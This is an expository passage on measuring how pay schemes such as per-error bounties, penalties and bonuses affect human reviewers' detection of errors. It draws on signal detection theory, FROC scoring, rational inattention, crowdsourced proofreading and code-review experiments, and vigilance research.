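### Matching a flag to an error

Someone has to decide whether a flag points at a known error. For round lesions, Chakraborty suggests counting a mark if it falls within one lesion diameter of the centre, so a mark for a 10 mm lesion can be up to 10 mm away. He advises against applying any such rule rigidly, and would have a radiologist outside the study judge unclear marks.

Researchers use quite different rules for how close a mark must be to its target to count as correct. *Endoleak detection with photon-counting detector CT at various radiation doses* tested readers on simulated leaks around an artificial blood vessel and accepted marks within 5 mm, because a 6 mm allowance would have left room for another leak in between. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* required a mark to be within three quarters of the lesion's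 diameter and no more than 3 mm away. As *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* points out, an arbitrary distance makes the FROC curve arbitrary too. A strict rule can also hide partial knowledge. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, many clicks that counted as wrong suggested that the radiologist had some idea where the mass was.

The same problem arises in text, although the distance between a flag and an error can't be measured in millimetres. If a proof drops a minus sign on line 12 and reaches an absurd bound on line 30, a reviewer may flag line 30. Whether that counts as a hit depends on what the client needs. An author repairing the proof could probably trace the fault back from line 30, but a machine that corrects single lines could not. Every pay scheme under comparison must be scored by the same rule, or the scheme with the looser rule will seem to produce better reviewers.

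A study also needs a rule for duplicates. Chakraborty notes that radiologists rarely mark one spot several times but that detection software often does, so its designers merge neighbouring marks. A reviewer paid per flag has a motive to report the sign error on line 12 and its consequences on lines 18 and 30 as three errors, and a study should count them as one.

### Nitpicks and the second cut-off

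A correct flag can still waste the client's time. For example, a client who wants to know whether a theorem holds gains little from hearing that an equation is misnumbered. Such a flag is a nitpick rather than a false alarm, because the error is real.

The reviewer in effect judges whether each place in the document is wrong and whether it matters, with a cut-off for each judgement. A bounty that pays the same for any genuine error gives the reviewer a reason to lower both cut-offs. The invented counts below illustrate each change on documents with 20 major and 60 minor errors.

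| | Flat fee | Lower cut-off for "is it wrong" | Lower cut-off for "does it matter" | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors flagged, of 20 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Minor errors flagged, of 60 | 6 | 9 | 33 | 8 |
| False alarms | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Total flags | 20 | 38 | 52 | 27 |
| Share of flags that are true | 80% | 58% | 85% | 85% |
| Share of flags that are true and major | 50% | 34% | 21% | 56% |

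A reviewer who starts flagging passages that are less likely to be wrong raises more false alarms. Flagging errors that matter less adds many true but minor flags, and a few false alarms because some minor complaints are mistaken. True flags make up 85% of the total for both a reviewer who has started to nitpick and one who reads more closely, so a client who tracks only that share cannot tell them apart. If the client paid a bounty for every true flag, it would pay for 44 from the nitpicker and 23 from the careful reader.

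To detect the difference, researchers have to sort the known errors by severity before any reviewer sees them, and count hits on major and minor errors separately. They can also ask reviewers how sure they are of each flag and, separately, how serious the error would be. *Minimum lesion detectability as a measure of PET system performance* combined the two in one scale. Its observers gave 2 to a spot that would affect a patient's treatment, 1 to a spot that could be mistaken for noise and would not affect treatment, and 0 to a spot they could not see. The scale had no score for an obvious spot that would not affect treatment.

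Free-response analysis can account for severity with the weighted AFROC curve, which divides a total weight of 1 among the errors in each faulty document according to their importance. Chakraborty works through a miniature study with 4 healthy and 5 diseased cases, in which the reader marked 8 of 9 lesions. The area under the curve is 0.847 without weights and 0.7425 with them. Part of the drop comes from giving each case equal influence, however many lesions it has, but about two thirds comes from a single case, where the reader marked a lesion of weight 0.1 and missed one of weight 0.9. In *Chapter 34 Analyzing FROC data* he recommends equal weights unless there are strong clinical reasons for unequal ones, presumably because a researcher who can choose the weights afterwards can influence the result.

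### What a study needs in order to separate sensitivity from criterion

To measure the hit rate, a researcher must know how many errors a document contains, and the simplest way to ensure this is to plant them. Radiologists do this with phantoms, artificial bodies containing simulated lesions. In 1986, in the first application of free-response analysis to something like clinical work, readers used a clear overlay to mark simulated lesions in a phantom chest. Planted errors in a document serve the same purpose, whether or not they affect anyone's pay. Researchers can use clean items, which are known to contain no errors, to measure how often reviewers object to correct work.

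Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, since people tend to insert errors that are recognisably wrong. A document with planted errors may also contain errors that nobody knew about, so a specialist has to examine each flag that doesn't match a planted error. Otherwise, a real discovery would count as a false alarm. Short items, such as a single lemma that several people have checked, are easier to certify as error-free than whole papers.

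Confidence ratings, the safeguard against unequal spreads, give several ROC points from one set of judgments. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, observers rated mammograms on a numerical scale, and the researchers cut the ratings at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 to get nine pairs of hit and false-alarm rates.

Suppose a reviewer's impressions of wrong items have a standard deviation 1.5 times that for sound items, and average 2 units higher, where one unit is the standard deviation for sound items. With a cut-off 1.5 units above the average for sound items, the hit rate is 63%, the false-alarm rate is 7% and d' is 1.83. If a bounty lowers the cut-off to 0.5, the hit rate rises to 84% and the false-alarm rate to 31%, while d' falls to 1.50. The reviewer seems worse at telling errors from sound work, although only the cut-off has changed.

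The remedy is to plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, explains that the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two spreads. The slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67, in the example, and would be 1 if the spreads were equal. The sensitivity measure d'e can be read from the point where the line crosses the diagonal on which the hit rate equals the correct-rejection rate. In the example, d'e is 1.6 at either cut-off. When Kornbrot compared several measures on data from four people who judged the lengths of lines, those based on the area under the ROC curve were the most consistent.

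A small study will miss most real effects of pay. If reviewers find 60% of seeded errors under a flat fee and 70% under a bounty, a study needs about 350 seeded errors under each scheme to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. In practice it would need more, because this calculation assumes that detections are independent, and detections in the same document or by the same reviewer are not.

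The number of clean items also affects d', because of the correction for a false-alarm rate of zero. A reviewer who flags none of 10 clean items has a corrected rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. With a hit rate of 80%, that gives a d' of 2.53. With the same hit rate, flagging none of 100 clean items gives 3.42. The difference comes entirely from the number of clean items, so that number should be the same when comparing two pay schemes.

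### Why the confirmed share and F1 cannot do this

Many evaluations report the confirmed share, also called precision, or the F1 score, which combines precision with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Neither the confirmed share nor F1 separates sensitivity from criterion. The cautious and eager reviewers of the 125-claim document both had a d' of 2, but the cautious one had a confirmed share of 71% and an F1 of 0.69, while the eager one had a confirmed share of 43% and an F1 of 0.58. A third reviewer with 14 hits and 9 false alarms also has an F1 of 0.58, with a d' of only 1.5. The same F1 can therefore come from an able reviewer who flags too much or a weaker one with a more suitable cut-off.

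Both measures also depend on how common errors are. If the document had 5 wrong claims instead of 25, the cautious reviewer would still catch 69% of errors and flag 7% of sound claims, but the confirmed share would fall to about 30% and F1 to about 0.42. A client who introduced a bounty just as the documents started to contain fewer errors might blame the bounty for the fall.

F1 is no use at all on clean documents, where it is 0 after one false alarm and still 0 after fifty. It can be a reasonable target for a client who always reviews similar material and cares about misses and false alarms equally. And where a published evaluation gives both the hit rate and the confirmed share, along with the prevalence p, a reader can recover the missing quantity:

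false-alarm rate = hit rate × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − confirmed share)/confirmed share]

For the cautious reviewer this is 0.68 × 0.25 × 0.41, or 0.07. The formula works only where the sound items are countable.

### The adjudicator as a second detector

All these measures require someone to know which flags are right. Under a bounty, that person is the adjudicator, who, like the graders, applies a cut-off to uncertain evidence. *Gold standards and expert panels* (Miller, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2004) describes the same situation in medicine, where surgeons seldom remove small lung nodules to identify them, so studies commonly rely on a majority or unanimous vote of experts.

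The choice of vote has a large effect. In *Assessment of radiologist performance* (2009), four experienced chest radiologists independently marked nodules on 25 CT scans. The researchers combined the marks of two or three radiologists into a list of "true" nodules and tested the others against it. The list had between 15 and 89 nodules, depending on the combination. One radiologist marked 54 nodules, and the table compares those marks with three lists drawn from the other three radiologists. The last two rows are calculated from the published sensitivities.

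| A nodule is "true" if marked by | Any of the three | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules on the list | 87 | 42 | 16 |
| Share of them that the radiologist found | 57% | 81% | 94% |
| Marks that count as false | 4 | 20 | 39 |
| Confirmed share | 93% | 63% | 28% |

As the standard becomes stricter, the share of the radiologist's marks that are confirmed falls from 93% to 28%, even though the marks stay the same. The hit rate rises, because the nodules that everyone agrees on are the easy ones. A client who runs a bounty usually sees the flags but not the full list of errors, so they would see the confirmed share fall but not the hit rate rise.

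The same thing can happen with two adjudicators who are equally good at telling correct flags from mistaken ones. Suppose a reviewer files 40 flags, of which 28 are correct. A lenient adjudicator accepts 95% of correct flags and 30% of mistaken ones, and a strict one accepts 70% and 5%. Both have a d' of 2.17, but the lenient one accepts about 30 of the flags and the strict one about 20. The reviewer's confirmed share is 76% with the lenient adjudicator and 50% with the strict one, so at $20 per accepted flag the reviewer earns about $600 or $400.

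An adjudicator's cut-off also changes what it pays to report. Let a be the chance that the adjudicator accepts a correct flag and e the chance of accepting a mistaken one. If these chances don't depend on how suspicious the step looked to the reviewer, flagging pays when

P ≥ [f/(b + f) − e]/(a − e)

With a perfect adjudicator, a is 1 and e is 0, which gives the earlier formula. The threshold is 20% with a $20 bounty and a $5 penalty. The strict adjudicator raises it to 23%, and the lenient one lowers it below zero, because even a pure guess has a 30% chance of earning $20 and a 70% chance of costing $5, for an average gain of $2.50. The incentive to guess is probably weaker in practice, since adjudicators are less likely to accept a silly guess than a plausible mistake, but lenient judging can still cancel the effect of an otherwise adequate penalty.

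Researchers can measure adjudicators as they measure reviewers, by slipping test flags into the queue, some pointing at seeded errors and some at clean items. In a comparison of pay schemes, the same adjudicators should judge the flags from all the schemes, in mixed order and without knowing which scheme produced which flag. If they judge one scheme's flags first and tire or grow impatient before the next, any resulting change in their cut-off for accepting flags will look like an effect of pay.

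## Whether pay buys better detection

Payment can raise d' only by changing how the reviewer works, for example by leading them to spend longer on each step, redo the algebra instead of skimming it, or read up on the lemmas that a proof relies on. This all takes time, so whether a bounty improves detection depends on how much more the reviewer earns by telling errors from sound work better, and on whether the extra work helps them do so.

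Better pay can also attract different reviewers. Experimenters usually remove this effect by assigning people to payment schemes at random, so their results measure how pay affects a given reviewer. A client who raises a bounty will see the two effects combined.

### What closer reading earns

The reviewer of the 40-step document, which contains 2 errors, earns $20 for each error confirmed. Suppose this reviewer has a d' of 1.5 when skimming and 2.5 when working through every step. The table shows average earnings per document if the reviewer always uses the cut-off that earns the most.

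| Penalty | Not reading (d' of 0) | Skimming (d' of 1.5) | Working through (d' of 2.5) | Gain from working through instead of skimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $1.97 | $15.38 | $13.41 |
| $5 | $0 | $8.46 | $23.59 | $15.13 |
| $1 | $2.00 | $22.33 | $31.76 | $9.43 |
| $0 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $0 |

With no penalty for false alarms, a reviewer earns the most by flagging all 40 steps, whatever the document contains. Closer reading can't increase their pay, because information about a step is worth money only if it might change whether they flag it.

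Most experts would be too embarrassed to flag everything, so the zero in the last row is an extreme case. If the reviewer refuses to file weak flags and keeps the cut-off at 1.79 even though false alarms carry no penalty, skimming earns about $15 and working through earns about $30. A bounty without a penalty then rewards closer reading, but only as long as the reviewer keeps refusing to file weak flags, since flagging everything would earn more.

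The size of the penalty also affects how much a reviewer gains from each kind of effort. With a $1 penalty, skimming earns $20 more than not reading, and working through adds only another $9. With a $20 penalty, skimming earns about $2 more than not reading and working through adds another $13, so a reviewer has little reason to start unless they plan to be thorough. Working through adds the most, about $15, when the penalty is between $5 and $10.

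Closer reading helps the client because the reviewer catches more errors without raising more false alarms. With the $5 penalty, the reviewer who works through every step catches 1.5 of the 2 errors instead of 0.8 and raises 1.2 false alarms instead of 1.4.

Doubling both the bounty and the penalty leaves the reporting threshold at 20% but doubles the gain from closer reading to about $30. Larger amounts can therefore make more effort worthwhile, even when their ratio stays the same. If working through the document takes an extra hour that the reviewer values at $25, they will skim it when the bounty is $20 and the penalty is $5, but work through it when the amounts are $40 and $10.

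Buying effort this way can be expensive. The client's average payment rises from $8.46 to about $47 per document for 0.7 more errors found, or about $55 per additional error. Much of the increase pays for errors the reviewer would have found anyway.

### Choosing how closely to look

Signal detection theory takes the reviewer's evidence as given. Economists have a theory, called rational inattention, in which people choose how much evidence to gather. Gathering it costs them time or concentration, and they gather more when a right answer is worth more. In the simplest version, a person earns a reward r for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and chooses the probability P of being right that maximises

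r × P − C(P)

where C(P) is the cost of reaching that accuracy.

The effect of a higher reward depends on how the effort required grows with accuracy. Suppose a person guessing among five answers is right 20% of the time, and raising accuracy to P takes effort equivalent to 100 × (P − 0.2)² in units of the reward. If each correct answer earns r, the person does best by choosing P = 0.2 + r/200. Accuracy then rises steadily with the reward, from 40% at a reward of 40 to 60% at a reward of 80.

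If the cost is a fixed amount, a higher reward improves accuracy only when it crosses a threshold. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, illustrate this with a person who is right 30% of the time for free and 80% of the time at a cost of 30. The extra 50 percentage points are worth the cost only if the reward exceeds 60, so raising the reward from 10 to 50 or from 70 to 100 changes nothing. Checking a proof may have a fixed cost of this kind, because a reviewer often has to reconstruct the whole argument before any single step makes sense.

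Dewan and Neligh tested the theory on 81 people at Columbia University. Each person saw 100 screens of 38 to 42 dots and could take as long as they liked to say how many there were. The reward for a correct answer varied across every whole number from 1 to 100 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a prize of $10 or $20.

For 70 of the 81 participants, the researchers could not reject the theory, which mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. Only 42 of those 70 were detectably more accurate at higher rewards. A model with a single jump in accuracy fitted 10 of the 42 best, and various smooth curves fitted the others. Some of the people who seemed not to respond may have responded too weakly for 100 answers to show it. The stakes were also low, since only one screen in each half of the session counted towards a prize, and even the highest reward was worth only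 10 or 20 cents on average.

Other laboratory studies have also found that accuracy can respond to pay. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, found that in simple cases people adjusted their attention to rewards as rational inattention theory predicts. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that attention responded to incentives, but not in the way the most common formula for the cost of attention implies.

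The people counting dots earned the reward only for a right answer, and choosing one number meant giving up the other four. They couldn't make extra guesses without risk, as a grader can when there is no penalty for false alarms. Their results therefore support the idea that paying for accuracy can improve it, but don't show what a bounty without a penalty would do.

### Proofreading for a bonus

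Proofreading is closer to what a reviewer does. Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to find typos and enter the line number, the misspelt word and the correct spelling for each. They compared a $0.50 base payment alone with the same payment plus either a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos or an extra $1 regardless of performance. They also guaranteed half of the workers in each group the base payment for finding a single typo.

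A further experiment with 585 workers varied the performance needed for the $1 bonus. The table gives the main differences from both.

| Comparison | Difference in typos found | p |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for finding 75%, against no bonus | +1.3 | 0.042 |
| $1 for everyone, against no bonus | +1.3 | 0.036 |
| Guaranteed base pay, against ordinary base pay (no bonus) | −1.5 | 0.015 |
| Guaranteed base pay, against ordinary base pay ($1 for everyone) | −1.3 | 0.024 |
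| $1 for finding 25%, against no bonus (further experiment) | +1.1 | 0.082 |
| $1 for finding 75%, against no bonus (further experiment) | +1.2 | 0.049 |
| $1 for finding 25%, against $1 for finding 5 typos (further experiment) | +1.9 | < 0.001 |

The bonus for finding 75% of the typos helped by about the same amount in both experiments, but an unconditional $1 helped just as much. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the rules of Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the workers found the task. A client there can reject poor work, which costs the worker the payment and damages their record. Workers who don't know how many typos are enough therefore have a reason to find more when the total payment is larger. This explanation also fits the effect of the guarantee, which removed the fear of rejection and lowered the number of typos found.

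To describe this, Ho and colleagues change the standard economic model of a worker so that it includes what the worker believes about the chances of being paid:

expected benefit = base × chance of getting the base + bonus × chance of getting the bonus − cost of the work

Under this model, workers believe that the quality of their work affects both their chance of being paid and their chance of being hired again. A flat fee therefore already contains some pay for performance whenever the reviewer thinks that poor work might lose them the fee or future jobs. An expert reviewer with a reputation to protect probably does think so. The gain from adding a bonus would then be smaller than a comparison with unconditional pay suggests.

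The bonus for finding 75% was still better value. The client paid an average of $0.97 per worker, against $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar, which implies that about 47% of workers earned the bonus. Compared with no bonus, the client paid about 36 cents for each additional typo found under the threshold bonus, and about 77 cents when everyone got the dollar.

The required share mattered less than one might expect, as long as workers thought they could reach it. Asking for 25% of the typos that others had found worked about as well as asking for 75%. Asking for 100% gave no significant improvement over no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "5 typos" found far fewer than those who had to find "25%", although 25% is at most 5 in an article with 20 typos. The workers asked for 5 did not stop reading any earlier. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers told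 25% may have thought they needed more than 5, because they didn't know the total.

In another comparison, with 451 workers, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and larger bonuses had a greater effect. On average, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, and most of the improvement had occurred once the bonus was large enough for them to notice.

Neither the count of typos nor the bonus accounted for correctly spelt words that workers reported, so the improvement could come partly from workers reporting words they were unsure about. I would guess this is a small part of the improvement, because spelling leaves less room for doubt than a step in a proof and workers had to type a correction for each word, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

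A task with pairs of pictures gives better evidence. Ho and colleagues showed 800 workers 20 pairs each, 10 identical and 10 slightly different, and asked which pairs differed. A false alarm lowered a worker's score as much as a missed difference. Workers who could earn $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right, bringing their total pay to $1.50, did better than every other group (p < 0.005), including workers who got $1.50 regardless of their score.

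Even here, a change of criterion could account for some of the gain. A worker with a d' of 1.5 and a conservative criterion of 0.5 gets 14.9 pairs right on average. Moving the criterion to the halfway point raises that to 15.5 with no change in d'. A worker already near the halfway point can do better only by looking harder.

### Tasks that respond to effort

Pay had no detectable effect on two other kinds of work. In the handwriting task, 220 workers transcribed two images of text, and some could earn a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right in one of them, without knowing which. Workers who weren't offered the bonus got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. On the image that Ho and colleagues chose for its difficulty, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it (p = 0.055).

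In the audio task, 400 workers transcribed ten short clips of speakers with heavy accents. Workers offered no bonus got 75.4% of the words right, which left plenty of room to improve, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference. Most of these workers probably could not make out the remaining words however often they listened.

Ho and colleagues think the four tasks differ in whether more effort produces better work. They call a task effort-responsive if more effort improves the results, and use time spent as a rough measure of effort. Among workers with no bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. In the handwriting and audio tasks, time and accuracy had no significant relationship. If the extra time caused the proofreading gain, finding 1.3 more typos would take about three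 more minutes.

The same correlation could come from differences between people, since conscientious workers may both take longer and spell better. Ho and colleagues say this part of their work does not establish causes, and four tasks is a small sample. But the idea has support from outside crowdsourcing. They cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 laboratory studies, in which paying for performance helped most on tasks where extra effort improves results, such as memory and clerical tasks.

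They suggest that before offering bonuses for a task, a client can pay a small group a flat fee and plot the quality of each person's work against the time they took. For a reviewing task, the client would plant errors and count both the errors found and the false alarms. If people who take longer find no more errors at the same false-alarm rate, a bounty is unlikely to improve detection much.

A person may also work harder for pay and still do no better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. After a first round with no bonus, they offered each student either $1.30 or $130 for a right answer. The larger bonus was more than a month's income for the typical student.

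Students working for the large bonus took about 40% longer than those working for the small one, but did not do significantly better in five of the six tasks. Error rates under the large bonus were between 40% and 90%. The experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

Performance improved significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 shillings, but the ball costs 5. People can catch this mistake by checking the first answer that comes to mind. Enke and colleagues suggest that in the other tasks, people lacked the right way of thinking about the problem, and that spending more time did not help them find it.

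One of those other tasks was to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, when 1% of women screened have it, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without. The answer is about 7.8%. Across all payment conditions combined, only 11% of answers came within 5 percentage points of this, and most of the others were too high. A reviewer of mostly sound work has to make the same calculation when judging how likely an odd-looking step is to be wrong. If reviewers get it wrong because they don't know the right method, paying them more for right answers will not correct the mistake.

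In expert review, a bounty could therefore increase detection of some errors and hardly affect others, even within a single document. A second, slower reading can catch a dropped minus sign, an untreated case or a misquoted theorem, as with typos and the price of the ball. An argument that fails for a reason the reviewer has never met is more like the accented speech, because extra effort may do little to reveal the flaw.

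Experts on incentives also tend to expect too much from pay. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, most of them researchers and the rest Harvard students who knew experimental economics, to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

### Why earlier studies found no effect

Before Ho and colleagues, several researchers had reported that paying online workers more, or paying them by results, did not improve their work. Shaw and colleagues compared fourteen incentive schemes and found little difference in work quality. Ho and colleagues point out that the performance bonuses in that study were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. We can't infer much about larger bonuses from that result, since a bonus of 5 cents on a base of 50 also had little or no effect on proofreaders.

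Yin and colleagues reported that the size of the bonus made no difference. Their bonuses ranged from 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent, and every group was offered one. If 4 cents was already enough to get workers to do their best, the study could not have detected any effect. These two results and those of Ho and colleagues are consistent if the effect of a bonus rises steeply at first and then levels off.

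Mason and Watts raised the pay itself instead of adding a bonus for quality. Higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do each one better, whereas the proofreaders who got an unconditional extra dollar did find more typos. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to instructions. Mason and Watts gave workers guidance that may have shown them how good their work had to be, so more pay did not make them try to do better, while the proofreaders had no such guidance. This explanation fits the effect of the guaranteed base payment, but Ho and colleagues did not test it on Mason and Watts's task.

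Very small bonuses may even worsen performance. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. Those offered a tiny payment per right answer did worse than those offered nothing, while those offered a large enough payment did better. Psychologists have suggested that a token sum reduces people's enjoyment of a task or their pride in doing it well, although they disagree about this. A client who tests a per-error bounty by offering a dollar or two to experts who are used to much more may learn nothing about the effect of a larger bounty.

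### Code review with both kinds of mistake counted

Bershadskyy et al. (2025), in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, measured false alarms as well as hits. They planted three bugs in a short Java program for sorting and searching, and asked 67 people, mostly students at a German university, to tick the lines that contained bugs. Participants knew the program did not work as expected, but not how many bugs it had.

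The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three payment schemes:

| Scheme | What the participant earned | Average F1 | Average time | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | €30 | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s | €30.00 |
| Bonus for finding every bug | A fixed sum plus a large bonus for finding all three bugs, less a charge for time spent and for each line ticked | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s | €14.61 |
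| Team bonus | €25 plus about €2.50 for each bug that the other people in the session found on average | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s | €26.74 |

A reviewer who found one of the three bugs and wrongly marked four correct lines as bugs would have an F1 of about 0.25. With nine correct lines marked, the F1 would be about 0.15. People paid the flat fee scored highest, the opposite of what Bershadskyy et al. had predicted.

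Chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers tested whether the flat fee did worse than each of the other schemes and got p-values of 0.90 and 0.92. Testing instead whether it did better gives p-values of roughly 0.10 and 0.08, before correcting for multiple comparisons. In their regression model, the estimated effect of the bonus for finding every bug was −0.17 on the F1 scale, with a standard error of 0.13, so the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a slight gain.

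Before the experiment, Chambers (2022) reviewed the plan in *Bug detection in software engineering* and calculated that 20 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Psychologists already call a difference above 1 standard deviation large. The final groups had 22 or 23 people.

Even with more people, the experiment would not have shown what a per-error bounty does, because none of its schemes paid reviewers for each bug they found. Under the bonus for finding every bug, someone who found two of the three earned nothing for them and was charged for ticking them. Only two of the 67 participants found all three. Participants who did not expect to find them all did best by ticking nothing and leaving early. People under this scheme did leave earliest on average, and had few hits and many misses. The proofreaders who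 had to find 100% of the typos faced a milder version of the same problem, because they were not charged for trying.

Under the team bonus, a participant's earnings depended on what the others found, so participants earned nothing for finding another bug themselves. Yet this group stayed the longest, eight minutes longer than those who could earn the bonus for finding every bug (p = 0.015 after correction). Their questionnaire answers showed some sign of more worry and distress, which Bershadskyy et al. take as a hint of social pressure. They did not score higher than the flat-fee group, although across all participants, those who stayed longer tended to score better.

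The plan, which Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2022) registered in advance under the same title, listed a reward for each correctly found bug and a penalty for marking lines among the possible components of pay. They intended to use a survey of software practitioners to choose which combinations to test. Of the 30 people whose answers they used, 12 said they would like a bonus for the quality of their own work, such as one for each bug, but the most popular combination was a fixed wage with a bonus for company performance. Nobody received or wanted a penalty for poor work.

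In proofreading, Ho and colleagues paid for the number of errors found but did not count false alarms, while in code review, Bershadskyy et al. counted both but did not pay for each error. An experiment to close the gap would need at least three bounty groups, working on documents with seeded errors and clean items. One group could earn $20 per error with a $5 penalty for each false alarm, another $40 with a $10 penalty, and a third $20 with no penalty. The two groups with a penalty have the same reporting threshold, so if the group with the larger amounts had a higher d', the most likely reason would be that the extra money had led to more careful reading. The third group would show how far reviewers lower their criterion when false alarms carry no penalty, and whether they still read closely.

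## Long sessions and rare errors

Ho and colleagues paid proofreaders to check a short article containing 20 typos, and the people checking the Java program spent about a quarter of an hour on it. Someone checking a long proof or technical report may read for hours and find two mistakes, or none. Psychologists have studied how well people keep watch for long periods since the Second World War, and how well they spot rare targets more recently, mostly using pictures and simple signals. People miss more targets when sessions are long and when targets are rare, and whether a bounty can help depends on why they miss them.

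### What changes as a session goes on

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth found that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. In his laboratory test, people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and noticed fewer of them as time passed. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes it as a consistent finding across decades of research.

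Explanations differ on what declines. A tired reviewer might become worse at telling errors from sound steps, or might demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. Or the reviewer might be as able as ever but sometimes stop paying attention and pass steps without really reading them. Suppose a reviewer starts with a d' of 2 and a c of 0.5, and three hours later the hit rate has fallen from 69% to 55%. The table shows what each cause would do to the other measures.

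| | Hit rate | False alarms per 100 sound steps | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 69% | 7 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Lower sensitivity | 55% | 13 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| More conservative criterion | 55% | 3 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| One step in five passed unread | 55% | 5 | 1.75 | 0.74 |

Lapses are the hardest to recognise. The reviewer in the last row judges every step they read as well as before, but the unread steps make both sensitivity and criterion appear to have changed.

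Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that researchers have persistently treated the decrement as a loss of sensitivity, even though many recorded only the hit rate. They suggest a task in which participants watch a series of images, 90% shown for 0.8 seconds and the rest for 1.12 seconds, and report the longer ones. Detection falls within about three minutes, compared with up to two hours in the classic tests, so one person can go through the decline many times. If researchers also used payoffs or instructions to make participants readier to respond, there should be enough false alarms to calculate d' and c reliably. When they wrote, nobody had reported doing this with the task.

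### Does attention run out or go elsewhere?

Resource theories hold that attention draws on a limited supply, which work uses up and only rest restores. If so, pay may make people try harder from the start, but it can't prevent the decline and could even speed it up. According to the opportunity-cost model, attention doesn't run out, but it can serve only a few purposes at a time, so attending to a dull task means giving up alternatives such as daydreaming or planning the evening. Once those alternatives seem more valuable, the task feels like an effort and people drift away from it. In that case, the decline should shrink if enough pay remains at stake.

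A study by Hopstaken and colleagues supports the opportunity-cost model. People worked at a task for two hours, and over that time their performance fell and their pupils responded less and less to what they saw. Both recovered when the researchers then offered a reward, so the participants still had attention to give.

Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) set out to test the two theories against each other in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. They used the same task as in their related 2014 experiment. A photograph of a city or a mountain fades into the next one about every 0.8 seconds, and participants press a key for each city and hold back for each mountain. Mountains make up 10% of the pictures. Holding back for a mountain counts as a hit, and failing to press for a city counts as a false alarm.

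The 2014 experiment compared an unrewarded group with three rewarded ones. One group could shorten the session by doing well, another earned money for good performance, and the third earned money and also saw a running total from time to time. All three had a higher d' than the unrewarded group and responded at a steadier pace. But d' fell over the session in all four groups, and the rates of decline did not differ significantly.

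That result fits both resource theory and the opportunity-cost model. Someone who earns a little for each correct response has less left to earn as the session goes on, so the task becomes less valuable compared with daydreaming. The 2016 experiments therefore compared two ways of putting the same $18 at risk. In one version, participants lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain, over ten minutes. In the other, they lost all $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked by a green outline. They were told it could appear at any time, but it always came after ten minutes, and the analysis covered only the first ten minutes.

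In both versions, a participant who held back for a mountain still lost the money if they had failed to press for the city just before it. Without this rule, participants could have kept their $18 by never pressing, just as a reviewer can collect every bounty by flagging every step when false alarms carry no penalty.

Each of the four groups had 18 people and did the task twice. The researchers excluded one person in group 1b from the analysis. The table gives the average change in d' per minute.

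| Group | First session | Change in d' per minute | Second session | Change in d' per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 (not significant) |
| 3 | One large loss | −0.03 (not significant) | One large loss | +0.02 (not significant) |

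With small losses, d' fell by about 0.6 between the first two minutes and the last two, regardless of session. When people faced one large loss, d' held steady in all three groups that had already done the task once. In first sessions with a large loss, group 1b declined as fast as people who earned nothing, while group 3, under the same rules, did not decline significantly. The two groups differed from each other (p = 0.038). Esterman and colleagues think that a new task may tire people by taxing working memory, whatever the stakes, and that motivation can sustain attention once the task is familiar. Practice alone did not keep d' steady, since group 1b still declined under small losses in its second session.

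They conclude that resource theory cannot be the whole explanation, because a steady stake could remove the decline. However, the stake may not have been steady. If participants knew the session's length and expected the green outline at a random moment, the chance that the next mountain would have it rose as time ran out. A 12-minute session contains about 90 mountains, so getting each one right was worth about 20 cents at the start and about $1.20 with 15 mountains left. Participants may have stayed alert because the expected reward for each picture kept growing.

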